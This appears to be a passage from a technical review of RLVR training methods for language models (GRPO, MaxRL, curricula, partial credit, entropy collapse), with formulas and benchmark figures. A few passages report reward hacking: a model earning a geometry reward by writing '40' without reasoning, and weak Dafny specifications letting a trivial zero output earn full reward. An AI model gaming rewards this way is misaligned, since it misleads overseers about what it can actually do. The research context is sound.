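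Multiple-choice scores also depend on whether the grading program can find the chosen letter. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compared four published 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. On three multiple-choice tests outside the training domain, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in how the models presented their answers. The GPQA-Diamond difference could have a similar cause.

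### What makes a wrong answer useful

Yang and colleagues produce wrong answers by adding an instruction to the problem. The model must answer as a student with one plausible misconception would, applying the misconception consistently without mentioning it. The group of eight answers then has six with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

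Any answer with a reward of 0 would produce the same advantages, but some work better than others. Using correct solutions with only the final answer changed brought the averages below those of ordinary GRPO, to 27.70 on the 1.7B model and 33.38 on the 4B model. The 4B model's score on AIME 2025 dropped from 27.4 to 4.0. A second version gave the model the beginning of a solution and had it continue towards a preset wrong answer. This averaged 30.29 on the 1.7B model and 37.31 on the 4B model, where it was still below GRPO.

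Changing only the final answer probably fails because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The sound reasoning before the altered number gets −1.73, while similar reasoning in the six intact solutions gets +0.58. These roughly cancel on average, leaving noise and a strong penalty on a number that the model would almost never have written after that reasoning. A solution built on a misconception goes wrong earlier, so more of the penalty applies to the steps that caused the error.

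Correct answers also differ in quality, and training can use those differences. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) took arithmetic problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had solved in all eight attempts and ranked its correct answers by how certain it had been of each token. Training the model to prefer the more certain answers raised its accuracy on a wider set of arithmetic problems from 10.6% to 29.3%, compared with 19.4% when it was trained to imitate correct answers.

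The same approach was riskier on GSM8K. Rankings by a stronger model raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%, and random rankings left it at 67.7%. The model's own rankings lowered accuracy to 55.4% with one of the two training algorithms. These rankings correlated slightly negatively with the stronger model's, so on average they favoured answers that the stronger model ranked lower.

### A larger update without more information

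Zero-padding tests whether a non-zero advantage is enough by itself. If all G answers are correct and the group gains k imaginary zeros, each correct answer gets

A = √( k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) )

For a group of eight, this is 0.33 at k = 1, 0.58 at k = 3 and 0.97 at k = 8. With three zeros, the correct answers get about the same upward push as in a group with two deliberately wrong answers. But the zeros have no text, so the model has no wrong answer to move away from.

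On the 4B model, zero-padding scored below ordinary GRPO at every setting. The averages were 36.60, 32.90, 35.87 and 32.36 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 8, and 34.51 when k varied at random. Three of the five were below the untrained model's 35.76.

The policy gradient suggests why. The average of ∇log π over correct answers, g₊, equals (1 − p)(g₊ − g₋), where g₋ is the average over incorrect answers. At p = 0.99, g₊ is only a hundredth of the difference between the two averages. Reinforcing all correct answers equally therefore has very little effect on average, but each step still favours whichever eight answers the model happened to sample. A larger advantage amplifies this noise as much as the signal.

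The results only partly fit the theory. On the 1.7B model, zero-padding with k = 3 produced about two-thirds of the improvement that wrong answers did, and the 4B model's scores didn't fall steadily as k rose. Training used AdamW, an optimizer that largely cancels uniform changes in the size of the gradient, so the parameter updates may have differed less in size than the advantages did. Some of the variation between settings is probably due to chance.

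### Mistakes the model would not have made

The deliberately wrong answers are off-policy data because the model wrote them in response to an instruction that isn't in the original problem. At p = 0.99, the model fails once in a hundred attempts, but a quarter of the answers in these groups are wrong.

This changes what the update does. The true gradient of the pass rate is p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋), where g₋ is an average over the model's own mistakes. Adding up the advantages in a group with two deliberate mistakes gives, on average and before any clipping,

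3.46 (g₊ − h)

where h is the average of ∇log π over the deliberately wrong answers. The factor p(1 − p) has gone, so the signal no longer fades as the model improves. But the update raises the pass rate reliably only if the deliberate mistakes resemble the ones the model really makes. Otherwise it mostly suppresses answers that were already very unlikely.

In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose Mixed-CUTS, which stays closer to the model's normal behaviour. It generates half of each group of responses by choosing at random among the model's most probable next tokens, usually excluding any below a minimum probability. They argue that these limits, together with clipping, keep the off-policy bias small. Clipping restricts how far an update can move the model, but it doesn't correct for the altered sampling, because the importance ratio compares two versions of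 the policy and doesn't account for how the tokens were chosen.

Results for Mixed-CUTS conflict. Liang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on the full MATH training set, and the model scored 41.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.6% for GRPO. When Yang and colleagues used Mixed-CUTS on saturated problems alone, it scored 10.7%, compared with 27.4% for GRPO. The different training sets may explain some of the conflict.

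The model's own rare failures are a safer source of wrong answers. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model solved 2,147 of the problems on 121 to 127 of the 128 tries. For each of these problems, they took one failed attempt, cut it off at a point from which the model would still reach the right answer about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. The model writes each continuation itself, and since about half of them succeed, a group of them will almost certainly contain both right and wrong answers.

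Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems reached 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, medium-difficulty problems reached 44.0%. The model also became better at recovering from a bad start, though it benefited less from a good one. The main drawback is that finding the failures took 960,000 rollouts before training began.

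Both groups repeated the process as the model improved. Kim and colleagues collected new failures after 600 steps, and another 600 steps of training raised the average to 45.0%, while continuing with the old failures never beat 44.5%. Yang and colleagues searched every ten steps for problems that the model had newly mastered and added them to the pool that received deliberately wrong answers. By step 80 they had added 443 problems, and accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%. It's unclear how much the added problems contributed, because Yang and colleagues don't report a matching run without them, and ordinary GRPO also produced a large gain on this test in the main experiment.

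### Why ordinary GRPO improved at all

Training the 4B model with ordinary GRPO raised its mathematics score by eight points, even though it had already solved each training problem in eight out of eight attempts and so should have received no signal. The likely reason is that some of these problems had true pass rates below 1. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.95 has a 66% chance of being solved eight times out of eight, and the next group of eight attempts then has a 34% chance of containing both successes and failures (1 − 0.95⁸ − 0.05⁸ = 0.337), which gives GRPO a signal.

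Yang and colleagues used batches of 128 problems. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.95, about 43 groups in each batch would contain both successes and failures. At a pass rate of 0.99, about ten would. Most of these groups would have one failure, with an advantage of −2.65, and seven successes, each with an advantage of +0.38.

The counts from Kim and colleagues suggest such problems are common. Their model solved 4,602 problems more than 120 times out of 128, but failed at least once on 47% of them. Most of that 47% would have looked perfectly solved in a test of eight attempts.

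Hidden failures can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues gained only 0.1 points from ordinary training on problems that their model was known to fail on rare occasions. Their model had already learned from a stronger model to write long chains of reasoning. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3 with its long-reasoning mode switched off, so their models may have had easier improvements left to make.

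### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of saturation by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. With eight rollouts per copy, the model attempted the problem 1,024 times per step. Training on the best single problem raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Both raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to about 74%.

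One of the most effective training problems asks what wind speed would produce a given pressure on a sail. The last step is finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The reference answer is 12.8, which the untrained model gave in only 6% of attempts. Training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps, but the benchmark average rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When the model was trained on a geometry problem instead, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, also after training accuracy had levelled off.

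Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. It continued even when the model's answers to the training problem became incoherent. By step 1,860, those answers mixed the correct sail calculation with multilingual gibberish, but the model's answers to test problems were still readable and it scored 74% on MATH-500.

Their explanation is that training accuracy never quite reached 100%. The training objective included an entropy bonus, which caused occasional mistakes by rewarding the model for being less certain of its next token. With 1,024 attempts per step, a pass rate of 99.9% produces about one failure per step, enough for one mixed group. The policy gradient did stay above zero after step 100. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average, and a higher sampling temperature added another 0.8.

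They also suggest that the solved problem limits exploration. The entropy bonus pushes the model to vary its answers, and the reward discourages any variation that makes it fail the problem. They did not test this idea.

### What one problem can teach

One problem contains very little mathematics, so most of the gain must come from abilities the model already had. Format alone accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer the checker could read, whether or not it was correct, the benchmark average rose to 29.2%, compared with 35.0% when they rewarded correct answers to the sail problem. On MATH-500, the untrained model repeated itself at the end of about 40% of its answers, which may have prevented it from giving a final result.

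Other tests suggest that the abilities were already present. Training for 20 steps with only the entropy bonus, and no reward for answers, raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, including the sail problem and a solution in the prompt raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem.

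The content of the problem still made some difference. When Wang and colleagues reduced the problem to the cube root alone, the average was 30.0%, barely better than with the format reward. When they changed the reference answer to 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, MATH-500 accuracy was 57.0%. An answer that the model could never guess did less harm, and accuracy was 64.4%.

The gains after saturation are harder to judge than the overall gain because the researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best benchmark average, out of as many as 100. Picking the highest of many noisy scores could account for part of a late rise of 3.4 points, but it is less likely to explain a rise of 9.9 points.

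Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on eight problems and measured the gains before and after saturation separately. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 29.7 points before then and by at most 1.5 points afterwards. Their stated objective has no entropy bonus, so the small late gain is consistent with Wang and colleagues' explanation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after only 55 steps, having gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues found that models that saturate this quickly often give correct answers that their reasoning doesn't support, and concluded that these models are memorizing the training problems.

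With a full training set, the pattern can reverse. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 20 passes over the MATH training problems. After the fifth pass, the model's success rate on those problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

Studies also disagree about how widely the benefits of training on a single example spread. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment with logic puzzles. If the model could sometimes solve the puzzle at the start, training on it improved performance on others of the same type but hardly helped with other types. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), however, found that training on a single mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better still. Before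 crediting such gains to better reasoning, researchers need to check whether they come from changes in answer format.

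## Training on problems the model almost never solves

GRPO learns little from very hard problems because the model rarely solves them. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), a group of eight rollouts contains a success with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, every rollout is wrong, so the group provides no training signal. This matters more than the missing signal on saturated problems, because the model has not yet learned to solve the hard ones.

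The rare successes are an unreliable training signal. When one of eight sampled answers is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38. All the positive reinforcement therefore goes to one answer, including its odd wording and any errors that happened to cancel out. That answer may also be a lucky guess. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce a pass rate of 0.001.

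*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes runs that each trained a model on a single problem, with ten problems at each of three difficulty levels. Training on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts gave lower and much more variable accuracy. Some of these problems improved the model, while others made it worse. In one harmful case, the model earned the reward for a geometry problem by writing 40 with no reasoning. Ten problems are too few to tell how often this happens.

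### Giving rare successes more weight

One response is to give each success more weight. Training objectives differ in the weight they put on ∇p, the gradient of a prompt's pass rate p. The plain average reward gives every prompt a weight of 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in large groups the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), or about 1/√p for a hard problem. Maximum likelihood, the objective used in pretraining, maximizes log p. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, its weight is 1/p.

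A model with a single parameter θ and pass rate p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) illustrates the difference. Its gradient is ∇p = p(1 − p). If θ follows the exact gradient of each objective, it grows at a rate of p(1 − p) under plain reward, √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and 1 − p under maximum likelihood. Integrating these rates gives the time needed to reach a pass rate of 0.5, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps.

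| Objective | Weight on ∇p | Time from p = 0.01 | Time from p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 1 | 108 | 1,013 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 20 | 63 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 5.6 | 7.9 |

For plain reward, the integral is ∫(2 + e^θ + e^−θ) dθ, and the e^−θ term contributes 98 of the 108 units. Starting from a pass rate ten times lower makes training take about ten times as long under plain reward, but adds only 2.3 units under maximum likelihood.

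These times assume exact gradients, which would require unlimited rollouts. With groups of eight, GRPO's expected weight never exceeds √7 (about 2.65), because at low pass rates almost every useful group has exactly one success. The large-group formula gives 32 at p = 0.001. With eight rollouts, the expected GRPO update would take about 44 units of time to raise the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 20 under exact gradients.

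*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, MaxRL, that gets closer to the maximum-likelihood weight. It averages ∇log π over the successful rollouts only, dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. If there are no successes, it makes no update. The average of ∇log π over successful answers is ∇log p, so with N rollouts the expected update is

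[(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p] ∇p

This is the maximum-likelihood gradient multiplied by the chance of seeing at least one success. It is also the gradient of a weighted sum of pass@k for k from 1 to N, with weights 1/k. Using more rollouts therefore changes what MaxRL optimizes and also reduces the noise. *RL2ML* (2026) generalizes the pass@k result to other objectives.

In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group mean, so the advantage is (r − mean)/mean and N in the formula becomes N − 1. With one success in eight, the success gets +7 and each failure gets −1. Both are 2.65 times the GRPO values, so MaxRL increases the noise from such a group by the same factor as the signal. It also gives hard prompts more influence relative to easier ones.

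The paper first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, where researchers can compute the maximum-likelihood gradient exactly. With enough rollouts, MaxRL came close to training with the exact gradient, while the plain policy gradient hardly improved when the initial pass rate was low. The paper then trained a 3-million-parameter model to navigate mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat the leave-one-out method with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

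The paper's experiments on larger language models used the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts per problem. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1 on all four benchmarks and had better coverage at large k. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model improved faster at first with GRPO, but MaxRL overtook GRPO after about 30 passes through the data.

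These tests don't show that the extra weight on hard prompts caused the gains, because the two methods also treat easy prompts differently. GRPO's large-group weight rises again as p approaches 1, while MaxRL's falls to 1. The tests also don't show that MaxRL can train a model that never succeeds, because the maze model first had a short period of supervised training to make sure that it sometimes succeeded. The paper also reports that MaxRL worked better when it skipped all-wrong groups than when it made their answers less likely, which counts against Nie and colleagues' explanation of their Sign results.

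### How easier problems make harder ones learnable

If what the model learns from easier problems carries over, training on them might produce a first success on a harder one, which no weighting can do. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of when this happens. They call it an implicit curriculum because the model learns the problems from easy to hard even though they arrive in random order.

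In their task, the model starts from a given state and applies a list of L moves, and it earns a reward of 1 if it names the correct final state. It can already carry out any single move almost perfectly, but it must still learn which move in the prompt to apply next.

Let Δ be the probability it gives to the correct next state minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. The reward is then approximately Δ^L, plus a small chance of guessing correctly, and the gradient is proportional to

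Δ^L (1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny for long problems until the model is reliable at each step. The second shrinks as the model masters the task. Suppose for simplicity that Δ is the same at every length. At Δ = 0.9, the product is 0.059 for 5 moves and 0.0009 for 45 moves, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the short problems. At Δ = 0.99, it is 0.0095 for 5 moves and 0.0064 for 45, so the long problems contribute about two-thirds as much as the short ones. In the full model, Δ is lower for longer prompts because attention is spread over more moves.

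How quickly the model progresses from shorter problems to longer ones depends on the ratio R between one length and the next. If R is moderate, the longer problems begin to provide a gradient while the gradient from the shorter ones is still strong, and the model improves steadily. If R is large, the gradient from the shorter problems has almost vanished by the time the longer ones become learnable, so reward on the longer problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly, a pattern known as grokking.

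Huang and colleagues prove that the plateau lasts for a time proportional to d^(C − 1) when R is large and at most d^(CR/(C + R) − 1) when R is moderate, ignoring logarithmic terms and factors common to both cases. Here d is the number of possible states, and C measures how strongly the pretrained part of the model responds to the correct move. For C = 6, the exponent is 5 when R is large and at most 1 when R = 3.

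The proofs assume that the model has one attention layer, that the rest of the model stays fixed, and that the number of states tends to infinity. They also assume that the order of the moves matters and that wrong sequences almost never lead to the right state. The problems differ only in length, whereas a hard mathematics problem may need a fact or technique that the model can't learn from easier ones. The theory also uses the exact average gradient, but in a real run with groups of eight and p = 0.001, 99.2% of groups provide no gradient, so plateaus could last longer than the theory predicts.

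Experiments with a small model broadly agreed with the theory. Trained on a single length, it learned problems with 5 moves but made almost no progress on 15 or 45. When Huang and colleagues mixed all three lengths, progress passed from the shorter problems to the longer ones. With a mixture of 5 and 35, the longer problems stayed near zero throughout, even though 35 moves are fewer than 45. (The moves in these experiments could be applied in any order with the same result, contrary to the theory's assumption, although Huang and colleagues argue that this matters little at such lengths.)

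They also used GRPO to train language models to multiply numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone, but when it trained on five-digit numbers alone, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps. With a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, the model began to learn the lengths one after another. With a mixture of three, six and nine digits, accuracy on six-digit numbers went through a long plateau, and accuracy on nine-digit numbers never rose above zero. This is good evidence that intermediate problems help, but weaker evidence for the predicted sudden progress, since the model had made no progress on the longest problems by the end of the run. The experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret because the mixture with larger gaps between lengths also contained harder problems,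 with up to 18 digits instead of 10.

A much simpler model supports the idea that order of difficulty matters most when rewards are rare. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, studied a learner that chooses a single number and earns a reward for landing near a target. If the reward falls off gradually with distance, the learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. If the reward is confined to a narrow region, starting five target-widths away instead of three makes learning several hundred times slower, and easier versions of the task help greatly. The model contains no language or reasoning, so it supports the general mechanism but can't be used to choose problems for a language model.

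### Problems that stay hard after a success

A model can make little progress even when it occasionally succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports 1,000 steps of training with a pass/fail reward on two kinds of puzzle. Success rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, where the player connects matching dots. At a pass rate of 2.4%, about 18% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so a complete lack of reward is unlikely to be the only reason FlowFree improved so little.

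Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, argue that some problems are unlearnable. They looked at mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model got it right at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30.2% of these problems were unlearnable, 25.6% were learnable and 23.5% never earned a reward.

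Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the obvious causes. They reused earlier successes so that every group had exactly one correct answer and seven wrong ones, but the unlearnable problems still lagged behind. Neither loosening the clipping limits nor removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model helped. Partly because the gradients of the unlearnable problems had little in common with those of other problems, they concluded that the model represents the unlearnable problems badly.

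Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* that "unlearnable" was too strong a word. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 problems, with eight rollouts per group. The model was still learning the supposedly unlearnable problems, at a little over a third of the speed of the learnable ones. Average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 steps on the supposedly unlearnable problems, compared with 0.112 on learnable problems and 0.380 on easy ones.

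The original definition hides such progress, since a problem whose pass rate rises from 0.1% to 9% still counts as unlearnable. The training record can hide it too if it omits groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. With groups of eight, every recorded group then has at least one correct answer, so the average reward can't fall below 0.125. When a problem's pass rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, its expected recorded reward rises only from 0.1254 to 0.1294. Once the model solves a problem every time, the problem leaves the record and its high score no longer raises the average. The recorded reward curve for a set of hard problems can therefore stay flat while the model improves on them.

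For this reason, Chakma and colleagues compared rates of improvement instead of final rewards. Some of the same distortion may still affect these rates, because the set of recorded problems changes throughout the run.

Having fewer useful groups explains only part of the slow learning. The unlearnable problems contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for the learnable ones. But 35 of the 156 problems in this analysis contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. The rare correct answers may have contained poor reasoning, but Chakma and colleagues had not saved the text, so they couldn't check.

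The labels are also unreliable. When researchers measure difficulty twice with eight rollouts per problem, the predicted overlap between the two lists of hard problems is 0.63, where 1 means identical lists. Sixteen rollouts raise the overlap to 0.73, and reaching 0.90 would take about 242. Combining several training runs made the labels less reliable. From the same 292 candidates, a single run labelled between 145 and 150 problems unlearnable. The published rule removed any problem that earned no reward in at least one of the five runs, leaving 74. Of the 218 problems it removed, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test with 128 attempts each. Removing only problems that earned no reward in any of the five runs left 228.

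Chen and colleagues' evidence about gradients has a similar weakness. They averaged the gradient over each problem's correct answers. Hard problems have fewer correct answers, so their average gradients are noisier and look less alike. In Chakma and colleagues' data, gradients were 2.3 times as similar among easy problems as among unlearnable ones. Using 11 correct answers for every problem reduced this ratio to 1.5, but only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had that many, and those were probably the easier ones.

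Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of excluding hard problems. One removed more than five times as much usable signal as the other, but test accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, so these results don't show that noisy labels ruin training. The exact rates may differ in other settings, because the experiments used a single small model and limited answers to 1,024 tokens, compared with 5,120 in the original scripts.

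### More attempts and partial credit

Sampling more rollouts is the simplest remedy, but it adds no information from outside the model. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.001, it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Chen and colleagues used 64 rollouts per group on the unlearnable problems alone and did not close the gap. They had excluded problems with no successes at all, so their result is little evidence about those.

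Partial credit adds information because someone has to decide what counts as progress. Suppose a programming task has 12 independent checks and the model passes each half of the time. It passes all 12 only once in 4,096 attempts on average, but almost every group of attempts will contain answers that pass different numbers of checks. *SETA* (2026), a study of models that work in the command line, found that rewarding the fraction of tests passed increased the share of tasks with useful variation in reward from 49% to 86%. More variation doesn't guarantee more complete solutions, since a model could keep improving only on the easy checks.

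Partial credit can also lead a model to meet a new requirement by breaking something that already worked. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) therefore gives zero to any answer that fails a test of existing behaviour. Otherwise, an answer that meets 3 of 12 new requirements scores 0.25. Another option is to use partial credit only at the start of training. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model that trained for 100 steps on per-test rewards and then switched to pass/fail improved faster and more steadily than one that used pass/fail throughout. The comparison used only one type of programming puzzle, on which success was rare but possible.

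The partial score has to come from something other than the model's own successes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. Two of them scored intermediate steps by letting the model continue from each one and counting how often it succeeded. The model never succeeded, so every step scored zero. The success rate stayed at zero with all four methods, though all four worked on an easier version of the task.

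A larger gain came from a run in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets a formal specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 problems. Code that the verifier accepted earned 1, and code that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1. The average reward on separate validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Compiling alone can't explain the increase, because an average of 0.581 requires at least 53% of answers to pass verification, even if all the others compiled.

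In GRPO, though, the 0.1 reward for compiling can have as much influence as a full reward, because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight compiles and none passes verification, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single fully verified answer would get if the other seven earned no reward.

Tan did not run a version without partial credit, so the Dafny result doesn't show that partial credit was responsible. The result also overstates how much programming the model learned, because many specifications were too weak. One problem required only a non-negative output, so returning zero earned full reward. Tan then removed tasks with obvious flaws, drew on a wider set of sources, and trained the model again. The validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150.

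Tan's next run used a 30-billion-parameter model and let it revise its code after reading the verifier's error messages. Code that compiled earned partial credit, and the share of validation attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%. The share that passed verification rose only from 1–2% to about 10%.

### Help from a stronger model

Training directly on a stronger model's solutions may be inefficient. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover from errors inserted into their reasoning, a task the models rarely managed at first. The models gave lower probability to corrections written by GPT-5 than to corrections they had written themselves after seeing the error pointed out. To first order, the gain from imitating a correction is proportional to the probability the model already gives it, so a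 less probable correction helps less, assuming the two corrections have gradients of similar size. Chen and colleagues also tried supervised training on correct answers from another model, but the unlearnable problems still lagged behind.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the teacher's answer in the prompt instead. When the student solves a problem less than half the time, it also gets a version of the problem that includes one correct answer from the teacher and one of its own wrong answers, unlabelled and in random order. Another version lists only wrong answers, labelled as wrong. The student still writes its own solutions, so the update doesn't train it to reproduce the teacher's text. Even if the student just copied one of the two unlabelled answers at random, it would be right half the time, which is close to ideal for producing groups that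 contain both right and wrong solutions.

With a 27-billion-parameter teacher, the method raised a 0.8-billion-parameter student's average score from 41.0 to 50.3 on 16 tests involving images. GRPO reached 45.5 when it also repeated difficult problems. A 2-billion-parameter student reached 62.0 with the method, compared with 59.2 for the same version of GRPO. The test prompts did not include the teacher's answers, so the students improved even on problems they had to solve without help.

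The gains don't show that the method helps the student learn to solve problems it could never solve before. Lee and colleagues count as hard any problem the student solves less than half the time, and they don't report separate results for problems with no successes. On AIME 2026, the smaller student scored zero both before and after training.

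## When the model's word choices become nearly certain

During RLVR, a model usually becomes more certain of each next token, and its policy entropy often falls almost to zero. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Accuracy tends to level off at about the same time, and many papers attribute this plateau to the collapse, because a model that always writes the same thing can't discover anything better. Experiments clearly show that entropy falls, and the mathematics explains why, but it is less clear that the fall causes the plateau.

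### An early fall and a curve that fits it

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They sampled eight rollouts per prompt, and the objective had no term to reward entropy or keep the model close to its starting point. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

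In each run, one curve described the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. It equals 1 when the model is certain and 2 when two tokens each have probability 1/2. The formula predicts a ceiling of R = b − a at zero entropy. At any other entropy, the accuracy still to be gained is a(exp(H) − 1). If a were 0.3, for example, that would be 19 percentage points at H = 0.5 but only 3 at H = 0.1.

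Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms, including GRPO and the leave-one-out method, followed the same curve.

The forecast is less impressive than it sounds because the first 36 steps were about 15% of the run, and if these runs followed the average pattern, most of the gain had already happened by then. Many smooth curves will also fit two quantities that change quickly and then level off.

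The formula also does not show that low entropy holds accuracy back. In the formula, accuracy rises as entropy falls, so reading it as cause and effect would imply that the model should be made certain as soon as possible. Cui and colleagues instead treat entropy as a finite supply that the model uses up to gain accuracy. They limit the claim to runs without entropy control and note that other models and off-policy data have produced different patterns.

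### Why entropy falls

A language model gives each possible next token a score z(a), called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Differentiating the entropy at one position gives

∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a) [log π(a) + H]

Multiplying by a small change in each logit and adding up gives the change in entropy. Since the average of log π is −H, the sum is a covariance over tokens sampled from the policy:

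ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

Entropy therefore falls when training raises the logits of likely tokens relative to those of unlikely ones.

How training changes the logits depends on the form of gradient. The usual derivation, which *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out step by step, assumes that every logit is a separate parameter and that the advantages at a position average to zero. With learning rate η, the plain policy gradient then changes each logit by ηπ(a)A(a), so

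ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

The natural policy gradient adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. It changes each logit by ηA(a), which removes the extra π(a) from the covariance.

Suppose a model chooses between tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of this distribution, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.802 nats. One token leads to a reward of 1 and the others to 0, and η is 1.

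| Correct token | Advantages of A, B, C | Logit changes, plain gradient | Entropy change, plain | Entropy change, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | +0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | −0.099 | −0.312 |
| C | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | −0.07, −0.02, +0.09 | +0.032 | +0.150 |

Rewarding the most likely token lowers the entropy to 0.700, and rewarding the unlikely token C raises it to 0.834. These values, recalculated from the probabilities after the plain update, are close to the approximation. The rise is temporary if C remains the only correct token. C eventually becomes the most likely token, and further training then lowers the entropy as the model becomes certain of C.

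Across a whole run, entropy should fall if the answers that pass are mostly ones the model already favoured. Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, using one update per batch and treating each whole answer as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's confidence was a better guide to correctness. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, which consistently gave higher probability to answers with positive advantages than to those with negative ones.

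A real network shares its parameters across positions, so an update to one token also affects others. The measured curves suggest that the simplified theory still predicts the overall trend.

### From certain tokens to missing advantages

Entropy collapse could remove GRPO's training signal. As the model became certain of its tokens, its rollouts would become alike and all receive the same reward, which would make every advantage zero. Equal rewards give zero advantages by arithmetic, but the earlier steps need evidence.

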